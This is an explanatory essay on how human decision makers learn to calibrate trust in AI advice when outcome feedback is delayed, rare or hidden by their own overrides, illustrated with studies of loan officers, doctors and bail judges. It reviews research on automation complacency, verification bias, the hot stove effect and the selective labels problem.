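Some users fall between those who see every outcome and those who see none. A loan officer eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but a default may come two years after she followed the AI's advice. (She never learns whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid.) If the AI is very good, she may use it for months without seeing it make a mistake.

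### One result for many decisions

Delay alone doesn't have to make feedback less informative. If a loan officer hears that a borrower has defaulted and looks up what the AI recommended, she knows as much as if she had heard on the day of her decision. But in practice she has probably forgotten the application and why she agreed with the AI, and the bank may have replaced the model.

A loan officer learns less when feedback comes in batches. Suppose she is told once a year that the AI was right on 80 of her last 100 loans. Like a running score, this can calibrate her trust in the AI, but it can't help her tell its right advice from its wrong advice.

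The least informative feedback is a single result that many decisions produced together, such as her branch's annual profit. A bad year could be due to the AI's advice, her own overrides or the economy, and she can't count the AI's errors. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem, as when a program that gets its reward only at the end of a game has to work out which of its moves led to it.

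*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) uses a naval battle game to study how people handle this problem. Each game lasts up to seven minutes. Once a minute, the player decides how many of five aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to send to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommends a number for defence and another a number for attack. The final score appears when the game ends. Parakh and Feigh analysed data from 26 people, who each played six games of varying difficulty. The advisers were well trained in the medium and hard games and poorly trained in the easy ones.

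The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, and the attack adviser tended to recommend attacking early. Players scored best when they sent their defenders late and a few at a time. According to Parakh and Feigh, the timing of the attack mattered less.

After a game with a final score of zero, players who had attacked early often attacked late in the next game, even when they kept the same defence. Players who did change their defence became more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins (p = .043), which took them further from the late defence that worked best. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser, because they moved away from the attack adviser's recommendations when the defence adviser's were doing more harm.

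This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Parakh and Feigh inferred the blame from how people played. They asked players after each game how much they trusted each adviser but did not analyse the answers, and they don't report how often players followed either adviser.

The main statistical test also doesn't support their conclusion that players switched tactics more often after bad games. It is a regression on counts of games, and its coefficients can be converted back into those counts. In the larger of two analyses, 16 of the 24 games with an early attack ended badly, compared with 6 of the 23 games with a late attack. The significant result (p = .005) reflects this difference, so it shows only that early attacks went with bad games. It even suggests that attacking later was a sensible lesson to draw, unless the hard games happened to be the ones in which people attacked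 early. And since an easier game always followed a hard one, some players may have changed tactics because they were facing a weaker enemy.

The experiment also can't show how delay affects people, because nobody got faster feedback for comparison and a running score was on the screen throughout. No experiment seems to have given people the same AI advice and randomly varied whether they learned the outcomes at once, later or in batches. Some studies give no feedback at all. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants made eight decisions without learning any answers, because professionals often get feedback very late or not at all. So it is unclear how much of the benefit of immediate outcome feedback would remain if the feedback came a month late.

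### How long it takes to see a rare error

Users learn little about rare errors, even from prompt feedback. If an AI is wrong in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing at least one error in n checked cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases, the chance of seeing no error in 50 checked cases is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. A user must check about 150 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If the user checks only one case in ten, that takes about 1,500 cases.

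| AI's error rate | Chance of no error in 50 checked cases | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing an error, all checked | The same, one in ten checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.1% | 14 | 149 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 | 598 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 | 1,497 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 | 2,995 |

Most of the experiments on outcome feedback used AIs with error rates of 20% or more, and their participants saw errors within minutes. Li and Steyvers's participants, who learned very well how much to rely on an AI's confidence, saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, they would have needed about 1,250 trials to see that many.

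These figures assume that a check always reveals the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. People who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. If a check catches half of the errors, the 150 cases become 300, and the 1,500 become 3,000. The user also counts each missed defect as a success.

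A record without errors is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. Fifty correct recommendations in a row are still compatible with an error rate of almost 6%, by the usual 95% standard. Users of the same AI also form different impressions of it by chance. Out of 100 people who each check 50 recommendations from the AI with a 2% error rate, about 36 will see no errors, 37 will see one and 26 will see two or more.

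### Why people neglect rare events they could have expected

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) showed how much this matters for decisions. The researchers gave 100 students six choices, each between two gambles with small real payoffs. Half of the students read the odds. The other half could press two buttons to see sample outcomes, one per press, as often as they liked before deciding which gamble to play.

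In one choice, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points, which loses slightly more on average (3.2 points). Of the students who had read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned them by sampling. Using an AI's advice without checking it is a similar gamble, because checking takes a little time in every case, while an unnoticed error occasionally causes a large loss.

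Students sampled little, with a median of 15 presses per choice across both buttons. Small samples tend to contain too few rare events, and 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. All 12 students who had seen the 32-point loss less often than expected took that gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

People who seem to underweight rare events might be drawing sensible conclusions from samples that happen to include too few of them. Fox and Hadar raised this objection in 2006. Barron and Ursino (2013) discuss it in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, but argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. If sampling is the whole problem, users will treat rare AI errors properly once they have seen enough outcomes, but a longer record won't be enough if people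 also give rare events too little weight.

Hertwig and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility. The later half of each student's samples predicted 75% of the final choices and the earlier half only 59%, so recent outcomes seem to count for more. A rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent outcomes, however long the record is. The rare events in their study had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, so they were quite common compared with a good AI's errors.

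### Catching a rare failure

In all of these gambles, people saw every outcome they sampled. A user of a reliable system has to notice an error before learning from it, and research on automated cockpits and control rooms shows that people get worse at this as the system gets better. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that after about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks to do detected far fewer failures when an automated system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the system was their only job, they detected failures efficiently in both cases. The problem therefore seems to lie partly in how people divide their attention, which outcome feedback would not necessarily change.

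Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested the extreme case, in which the automation fails only once. Some participants steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and watched its engines at the same time. They were worse at noticing the one failure of the automated engine monitoring than at noticing engine problems when they had manual control. More of them caught the failure in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten.

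*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) used a similar task over three sessions and found that people trusted a more reliable system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse with experience, although experience should in principle give people a better estimate of the system's error rate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not help.

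Practice that includes failures may work differently. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. In training, it missed two of ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter told this group after each 20-minute unit how many faults they had detected. The aid worked perfectly for the other half.

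All students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it handled nine faults correctly before missing one. In the group that had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it. The first group had apparently learned as much from one missed fault as the second had from the training.

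But students didn't apply this lesson to the aid's diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The training had made students look at the instruments more often while no alarm was on (about 19 times a minute, compared with 14), but it hadn't made them verify the diagnoses more thoroughly. In an earlier study that Bahner and colleagues describe, training with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but not watch more closely for missed faults. So people seem to learn about the type of error they have seen, which is reasonable if the two functions differ in reliability. A user can therefore know one of an AI's weaknesses well and be unprepared for another.

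Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, from the same laboratory, later varied how long people used the aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. In *Misuse of automation*, they found that failures affected people more strongly than reliable performance did. This can still fit with the idea that people give rare events too little weight, if an error has a strong effect at first that fades as correct answers accumulate. Bahner and colleagues' test is too short to show whether a lesson from training would last through months of good advice.

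One in five of the students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis had checked all the instruments they needed to prove it wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that such people either discount the contradictory evidence or look at it without taking it in.

### Errors in one type of case

The arithmetic so far has treated errors as equally likely in every case. Suppose the loan officer's AI is always right about typed applications but wrong about half of the handwritten ones, which make up 4% of applications. Its error rate is still 2%, so she still needs about 150 checked cases to be fairly sure of seeing an error.

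But now she also has to discover what the errors have in common, and she can't learn that from one error. The application may have been handwritten, but it may also have been for a small sum, or from a young or self-employed applicant. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three errors, she needs about 310 checked cases, which means handling about 3,100 if she checks one in ten. In the meantime, every correct recommendation on a typed application raises her trust in the AI, although it isn't evidence about the handwritten ones. A colleague who never handles handwritten applications will rightly find the AI flawless, and the two may disagree about it without knowing why.

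Concentrated errors are harder to learn, but if she spots the pattern, she can check 4% of the applications and find every error.

People often don't spot such patterns. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), users judged from videos whether blood vessels were flowing or stalled, with help from an AI assistant that erred mostly on stalled vessels, mostly on flowing ones, or equally on both. Afterwards, 72% were unsure or said they did not know what kinds of errors it made, and 62% thought it erred equally on both types of vessel, whichever assistant they had. Of the 33 people whose assistant erred mostly on one type, only nine correctly identified which type. The study did not test whether people would notice a less subtle pattern more easily.

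People can learn an AI's pattern of errors sooner if they are told about it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who read a description of how the AI tended to fail knew this from the start, while people who only worked with the AI took time to notice it. On one task, classifying reviews, the people without a description eventually became as accurate as those with one.

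But the benefits vary. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) reports that teaching people where an AI does well or badly raised accuracy by 5.4% on one task and had no effect on another, where the AI was far better than its users. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found that such lessons made people better at predicting a language model's mistakes in 10 subjects and worse in 4.

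### Adding errors to the feedback

A trainer can also shorten the wait by choosing feedback cases that contain more errors than ordinary work does. Bahner and colleagues did this by having their aid miss two faults in ten. The best evidence on the side effects comes from a study of rare images in which participants had no AI advice.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment on a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, which are cancerous. They got feedback on a third of the images. Blasts made up 20% of the cells in the other two thirds. In the feedback images, they made up 20% for some participants and 50% for others.

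With realistic feedback, participants missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the healthy cells. Participants with the enriched feedback missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms. In signal detection terms, a greater readiness to say "blast" would produce this pattern even if no one got better at recognising blasts. The prizes may also explain part of the shift. They depended only on the images with feedback, so participants who saw 50% blasts there had a good reason to say "blast" more often.

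The same shift could happen with AI errors. Suppose the loan officer trains on 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and learns that a mismatch between the applicant's income and job is a warning sign. It appears in 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. In training, she sees it in 12 wrong recommendations and 4 right ones, so the AI is wrong in 75% of the cases with the sign. In ordinary work with the AI that errs 2% of the time, 1,000 recommendations include 20 wrong ones and 980 right ones. The sign appears in 12 of the wrong ones and 49 of the right ones, so the AI is wrong in only about 20% of the cases with the sign. If she overrides all 61, as her training suggests, she fixes 12 errors and makes 49 new ones, and her accuracy falls from 98% to 94.3%.

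She learned the wrong error rate from the enriched sample, but the sign she learned from it is still useful. If she investigates the 61 cases instead of overriding them, she will find 12 of the 20 errors while checking only 6% of the recommendations. Without the enriched sample, she would have needed about 1,000 ordinary cases to see 20 errors.

The obvious remedy is to tell her the real rate as well, but this may not be enough. Warning Bahner and colleagues' students that the aid could fail did little until they saw it fail, although that warning gave no rate. Epping and colleagues also tried keeping the feedback realistic and correcting people's answers afterwards. Some participants gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers used the images with known answers to adjust each person's probabilities. They then averaged nine people's judgements of each cell and adjusted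 the averages in the same way. With realistic feedback, the final labels missed only about 9% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of the healthy cells. But adjusting individual judgements alone made misses more common (around 60%), so this remedy needs a group of people judging the same case, which a loan officer working alone doesn't have.

Whoever chooses the training cases also has a lot of influence over what users believe. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) presents a way to teach people with selected examples of an AI's successes and failures. It warns that a trainer who fabricated the AI's predictions could teach workers any rule for when to reject its advice, and could push them to rely on it in high-stakes work.

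## Can someone who overrides the AI find out which of them was right?

If a trader bets against an AI's forecast of next month's wheat price, next month's price will show which of them was right. But when a doctor decides against a biopsy that an AI recommended, no one examines the tissue, and she may never learn whether the patient was ill. Banks and employers have the same problem with the applicants they turn down. These outcomes are censored, so neither faster feedback nor more cases would reveal them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that a company can therefore screen job applicants with a useless algorithm and never notice.

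### What the doctor sees

Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. It flags 150 for a biopsy, and 80 of those are ill. The doctor makes the final decision.

| | She tests (result seen) | She doesn't test (result hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags the patient | 100 patients, 60 ill | 50 patients, 20 ill |
| AI doesn't flag the patient | 20 patients, 5 ill | 830 patients, 15 ill |

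The clinician sees a result only when she tests a patient, so she can learn from overriding the AI only when she tests someone it had cleared. She did this 20 times and found five ill patients the AI had missed. She also dismissed 50 patients the AI had flagged. Because she didn't test them, she doesn't know that 20 were ill.

She and the AI disagreed about 70 patients, and each was right about 35 of them. Overall, each was right about 910 of the 1,000 patients. But the AI flagged 80 of the 100 ill patients, and she found only 65. Following the AI would have led to 30 more biopsies and found 15 more ill patients, which most doctors would accept for a serious illness.

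Her test results suggest that she recognises 100% of ill patients and the AI 92%, because she found all 65 of the ill patients she knows about and the AI flagged 60 of them. The true figures are 65% for her and 80% for the AI. The results also make the AI look far too quick to raise the alarm. It cleared only 15 of the 55 healthy patients she tested (27%), although it cleared 830 of all 900 healthy patients (92%). Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias and know it well from studies of diagnostic tests.

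Some of the ill patients she didn't test will come back with symptoms, but perhaps months later or to another doctor. Otherwise, hidden results come to light only by accident. In 1979, a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 applicants it had already rejected, largely because of their interviews. According to *Belief in the unstructured interview*, these students did about as well as the others through medical school and a year of further training. Fifty students are too few to rule out a small difference, but without the law, the school would have had no evidence of how the applicants it rejected would have done.

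### A doctor who learns only from her own tests

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, use a mathematical model to ask whether such a doctor would eventually discover if the AI is better than she is. They make these assumptions:

- The AI is either better than the doctor or worse, and this never changes. She knows how accurate she is, how accurate each type of AI would be and how common the illness is, but not which type she has.
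- She and the AI each form an opinion about every patient, and their errors are unrelated.
- She combines the two opinions correctly and tests if the probability of illness is high enough. If she were sure the AI was better, she would side with it in every disagreement. If she were sure it was worse, she would side with herself.
- She thinks only of the patient in front of her and never tests just to learn about the AI.
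- A test reveals the truth, and she then updates her belief that the AI is the better type. If she doesn't test, her belief stays the same.

Some invented numbers show what follows. The better AI judges 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy patients correctly, the worse AI 60% of each, and the doctor 75% of each. One patient in ten is ill, and she tests anyone whose probability of illness is at least 10%. With these numbers, she follows the AI whenever she thinks it is more likely to be the better type, and otherwise follows her own judgement. (In general, the model also has a range of beliefs in between, where she tests only if both of them suspect illness, or if either does.)

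After each test, she updates the odds that she has the better AI:

new odds = old odds × (chance that the better AI would have given this recommendation to such a patient ÷ the same chance for the worse AI)

A flagged patient who turns out to be ill multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and one who turns out to be healthy multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. Starting from 50%, one correct flag raises her belief to 60%, and one false alarm lowers it to 20%. It takes more than three correct flags to offset one false alarm.

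Now suppose she has the better AI and is following it. In 1,000 patients, it flags 90 ill and 90 healthy ones. She sees a false alarm for every correct flag, so her belief falls until she stops following the AI. She doesn't learn that it correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, because she didn't test them.

Once she follows her own judgement, she tests 75 ill and 225 healthy patients, including many the AI had cleared. The AI was right about roughly 270 of these 300, so her belief rises again until she goes back to following it, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Over the long run, she would follow the AI for about 43% of patients and make the right decision for about 82% of all patients, compared with 90% if she always followed it.

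She can also settle on the wrong belief. Suppose a loan officer has the worse AI, with the same accuracies, and 80% of applicants would repay. "Testing" now means lending, and she lends to anyone who is at least 80% likely to repay. If she starts by following the AI, it approves 480 good applicants and 80 bad ones out of 1,000. Six good loans for each bad one is enough to keep her belief in the AI rising. The AI also turns down 320 people who would have repaid, but she never learns this. If she had started by relying on her own judgement, she would probably have discovered that the AI was worse.

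De Véricourt and Gurkan compare this decision maker with two simpler ones. One always decides alone and only checks afterwards what the AI had recommended. The other always follows the AI. The table shows what happens to each, depending on how many cases are worth acting on. (The boundaries of 27.5% and 69.5% come from the accuracies in this example.)

| Share of patients who are ill, or applicants who would repay | Always decides alone | Always follows the AI | Overrides the AI when she thinks it best |
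|---|---|---|---|
| Under 27.5% | Learns the truth | Concludes that the AI is worse, even if it is better | Wavers for ever if the AI is better |
| 27.5% to 69.5% | Learns the truth | Learns the truth | Learns the truth |
| Over 69.5% | Learns the truth | Concludes that the AI is better, even if it is worse | May settle on the wrong belief if the AI is worse |

A summary from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, suggests that consistently overriding the AI can reinforce the biased learning. But in this model, someone who always decides alone learns the truth. Following the AI misleads her because it then determines which cases she sees.

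### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that she learns nothing from patients she doesn't test. The better AI in the biopsy example flags 180 patients in 1,000 and the worse one would flag 420, so she could find out which she has by counting flags. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she always learns the truth if she properly accounts for untested patients, using the AI's recommendation and her own opinion. In the biopsy example, giving this evidence about 31% of its proper weight would be enough. So censored outcomes alone don't cause the failure, and a fully rational decision maker would avoid it.

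Real doctors may find this harder. To draw the right conclusion from the number of flags, they have to know how common the illness is among all their patients, and they can't learn that from the ones they test. Real AIs also don't come in two types with known accuracies.

The model assumes that the doctor's errors and the AI's are unrelated, which makes it too optimistic about deciding alone. Suppose the AI recognises all the ill patients who look healthy to her and no others. The AI would be very useful, but it would have missed every ill patient she tested, so she would conclude that it was useless.

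Professional radiologists also combine the two opinions less well than the model's doctor does. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. Seeing the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average.

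### What mistrust changes

De Véricourt and Gurkan also study two kinds of mistrust. In one, the doctor gives her own opinion somewhat too much weight when deciding. She then starts and stops following the AI at different points, but she can still waver for ever or settle on the wrong belief.

It matters more if she exaggerates the AI's errors. If the doctor with the better AI counts each error as more than about 2.6 errors, her belief no longer recovers while she decides alone, so she becomes certain that the AI is worse and rejects it permanently. But some exaggeration can help. In the loan example, an officer who counts each error twice will correctly identify either type of AI, because the bad loans then count enough to reveal a worse AI that would otherwise look good.

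Simply starting out sceptical is less harmful. The doctor with the better AI decides alone at first, but her tests show that the AI is good, and she soon wavers like everyone else. Starting out sceptical makes the loan officer with the worse AI less likely to be misled.

The model also covers AIs that are useful in combination with the doctor's own judgement. If an AI flags patients sparingly, she should test everyone whom either she suspects or the AI flags. If it flags them freely, she should test only those whom she suspects and the AI also flags. Suppose her AI flags sparingly, but she is fairly sure that it flags freely. She then tests a patient only when her own suspicion and the AI's flag coincide. An AI that flags freely would have flagged more of the ill patients and more of the healthy ones, so every test strengthens her mistaken belief, whatever the result. She never finds out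 about the ill patients whom only the AI flagged, because she doesn't test them.

### The hot stove effect

The doctor in the model can recover from a low opinion of the AI because she keeps testing patients for her own reasons. But there may be a group of patients she would never test on her own. Suppose the AI flags some young patients who look healthy to her, and one in four of them is ill. She tests the first four. There is a 32% chance that none of them is ill. In that case, she may decide that the AI is wrong about young patients and ignore these flags from then on, so she will never find out that she was unlucky. A doctor who finds an illness among the first four will keep testing and eventually get an accurate picture.

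Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. People repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't, so they end up biased against options that seem worse at first than they are, especially risky or new ones. Denrell and March offer this as an explanation for behaviour that others attribute to risk aversion or an unwillingness to change. Similarly, a doctor who ignores an AI may seem averse to algorithms when she has only drawn a natural conclusion from four biopsies. (Why people reject good advice after seeing its errors is a larger question, which a later section takes up.)

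Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this bias remains even when people choose an option less often without giving up on it completely.

Denrell and March found that slower learning reduces the bias but has a drawback. If the doctor tested 12 young patients before making up her mind, the chance of finding no illness would be only 3%. But if the AI's flags for young patients were worthless, she would have done 12 pointless biopsies instead of four.

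### How people fill in what they don't see

People don't necessarily ignore cases whose outcome they never learn, although the model assumes they do. In the experiments in *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007), participants learned from selective feedback and partly reconstructed what they remembered from their general knowledge of the task. Three later experiments, in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, support the idea that people record an unseen outcome as whatever they think most likely. In some of these, participants' own decisions determined whether they got feedback, as when a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy.

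If the doctor with 1,000 patients did this, she would record everyone she didn't test as healthy. The table shows how she would then rate herself and the AI.

| Patients she counts | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|
| Only those she tested | 75 of 120 | 65 of 120 |
| Everyone, with untested patients recorded as healthy | 905 of 1,000 | 945 of 1,000 |
| Everyone, with the true outcomes | 910 of 1,000 | 910 of 1,000 |

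She fills in the gaps by assuming the AI was wrong about all 50 flags she dismissed, but it was right about 20 of them. She concludes that she is better than the AI, although they are equally good.

Filling in the gaps isn't always harmful, though, and Elwin and colleagues found that selective feedback did not impair people's performance. Filling them in would even help the model's doctor, who wavered because she ignored the healthy patients the AI had cleared. If she recorded her untested patients as healthy, she would be right about nearly all of them and would learn that she has the better AI. The loan officer who follows the worse AI would only become more certain that it is the better one, because she would assume that the 440 people it rejected would have defaulted, when 320 of them would have repaid. Neither set of experiments seems to have asked people to rate an adviser, so the effect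 of selective feedback on trust in advice is still a guess.

*Why don't they learn* suggests that managers do the same when they hire people. They often hear nothing more about the candidates they reject and probably assume that the rejections were correct. These apparently correct decisions accumulate and support the managers' belief that experience has made them good judges of people.

In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth asked in the Psychological Review why people are so confident in judgements that research shows to be poor. Part of their answer is that people find it hard to look for evidence that would prove them wrong. The outcomes people do see can also make their judgement look better than it is. If 80% of applicants could do a job well, a manager who hired at random would see about four out of five hires succeed.

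People who are overconfident for this reason may see no need for an AI's help. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) discuss the claim that people will seek help when the stakes are high enough, and note that this requires them to realize that they don't know.

### No direct test yet

No experiment seems to have given people AI advice and then shown them the outcome only if they acted. Experimenters have usually shown every outcome, as Biswas and colleagues did, or none, as in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, where participants showed no overall sign of learning. Neither design tests how people respond when their own decisions determine which outcomes they see.

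Such an experiment would be easy to run. Participants could play the doctor with a simulated AI and rate it after every patient. Half would see every outcome, and half would see outcomes only for the patients they tested. If people ignore untested patients, as de Véricourt and Gurkan assume, their rating shouldn't change after they dismiss one of the AI's flags. If they instead assume the AI was wrong, the rating should fall, even though they have learned nothing new about the patient. The experimenter would know the hidden outcomes and could reveal them at the end, whereas a hospital or bank would have to estimate them.

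## How can the outcomes hidden by overrides be recovered?

When a bail judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether he would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Records contain an outcome, or label, only for the defendants whom judges released, and judges don't choose those defendants at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that this makes it hard to compare a predictive model with the judges whose decisions produced the records. It also makes it hard to tell a judge how good her overrides are.

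### What the records leave out

For each case, let x stand for the recorded facts, d for the decision (1 if someone acted, 0 if not) and y for the outcome that would follow from acting. Acting could mean releasing a defendant, granting a loan or doing a biopsy. The records contain y only where d = 1. Evaluating an algorithm's advice requires P(y = 1 | x), the chance of the outcome among all cases with the same recorded facts, but the records only give P(y = 1 | x, d = 1), the chance among those where someone acted.

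The two differ if the decision maker knew something relevant that the records lack. Of two defendants with the same age and criminal history, the judge may have detained the one who threatened a witness. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) treats this as an identification problem, so more records of the same kind would not solve it.

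Some groups have no observed outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. An algorithm can only estimate how they would behave if released by extrapolating from the behaviour of other people.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 800 of the same 1,000 defendants, but not the same 800. Misconduct means missing a court date or being rearrested.

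| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends release | 700 people, 84 commit misconduct | 100 people, outcome hidden |
| Algorithm recommends detention | 100 people, 25 commit misconduct | 100 people, outcome hidden |

A simple comparison of misconduct rates can make the judge's overrides look worse than they were. Of the people she released on the algorithm's advice, 12% committed misconduct, compared with 25% of those she released against it. But the algorithm had already rated the second group as riskier, so the gap could appear even if she had released only the safest people it had advised against releasing.

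By overriding the algorithm, she released 100 people it would have detained and detained 100 it would have released. The swap was worthwhile if more than 25 of those she detained would have committed misconduct, but the records contain no outcomes for the people she detained.

The records don't include how many of the 100 people the judge detained would have committed misconduct if released. If the rate were 12%, as it was among the 700 similar-looking people she released, the algorithm's choices would have led to 96 cases of misconduct, compared with her 109, and she would seem to do worse. But if she had good reasons for detaining those 100 people, perhaps 40 of them would have committed misconduct, and the algorithm's total would be 124. If the true number is 10, its total is 94. Her decisions could therefore have prevented 15 cases of misconduct or caused 15.

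Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show that the naive difference equals the true difference plus a selection bias. The bias is the misconduct rate among everyone the algorithm would release, minus the rate among those of them the judge released. If the hidden number is 40, the bias is 15.5% − 12% = 3.5 percentage points, which would make a judge who does 1.9 points better than the algorithm appear to do 1.6 points worse. The share of real judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98% when the researchers tested the two extreme assumptions, that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct and that all of them would have.

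### Comparing judges who receive similar cases

Courts often assign cases according to who is on duty, so different judges receive similar defendants, and some judges release more of them than others. Suppose a second judge sees 1,000 defendants much like the first judge's and releases all 800 whom the algorithm recommends releasing. Of these, 94 commit misconduct. The corresponding 800 defendants before the first judge were probably about as risky. She released 700 of them, and 84 committed misconduct, so about 10 of the 100 she detained would have done so too. Her overrides therefore prevented about 10 cases and allowed 25.

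The contraction method from *The Selective Labels Problem* starts with the most lenient judge available. The researcher takes the people this judge released and removes those the algorithm rates as riskiest, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The outcomes of those who remain are known because they were all released, so the researcher can compare their misconduct rate with that of the people the stricter judge released.

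Contraction requires judges who differ in leniency but hear similar cases. It can't show what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judge does. It also keeps everyone that judge detained in detention, so it tests the algorithm only in combination with her decisions.

These estimates suggest that about 10 of the 100 would have committed misconduct but not which 10, so they can't be used to tell a judge the right answer after each case. At most they could support a summary of the judge's habits, and even that would be unreliable. With 1,000 cases per judge, an estimate of 10 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 0 to about 35. In the example, the overrides were worthwhile if the true figure was above 25, so the estimate wouldn't settle whether they were.

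### Bail judges and their algorithm

Angelova and colleagues used differences between judges to study 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A scoring system based on facts such as prior arrests recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason, and they overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations. Rotating shifts made the assignment of cases to judges nearly random.

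The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that no judge looked worse just for preferring to release more people. To estimate the missing outcomes, they took the defendants below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate for them against the misconduct rate among those released. They then fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This assumes the line stays straight beyond most of the data. For all defendants together, the line gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%, while a more flexible curve gave 13.5%.

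They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points), and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random (standard error 14). On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by six points, but it suggests that many judges were detaining the wrong people.

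The main result held when the researchers relied less on extrapolation (at least 87% of judges did worse). It also held when they weighted misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges cared more about violent crime than missed court dates (91%). It is less clear how many of the harsh overrides were deliberate. The researchers counted defendants who couldn't pay their bail as detained, so a judge who misjudged what someone could afford appears to have rejected the algorithm's advice. This may explain part of the less successful judges' poor results, since they were 9.9 points more likely to require money bail.

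About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The difference seems to lie in how they used information left out of the algorithm's score, since they overrode it about as often as the other judges and weighed the facts in the score in much the same way. The less successful judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less to race.

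Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Years of experience made no detectable difference, as one would expect if judges rarely see the outcomes that could reveal their mistakes. But with 62 judges, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The division between better and worse judges is imprecise. Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as "high-skill" if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group probably includes several who did worse. Still, judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise), so the differences between judges were not just luck.

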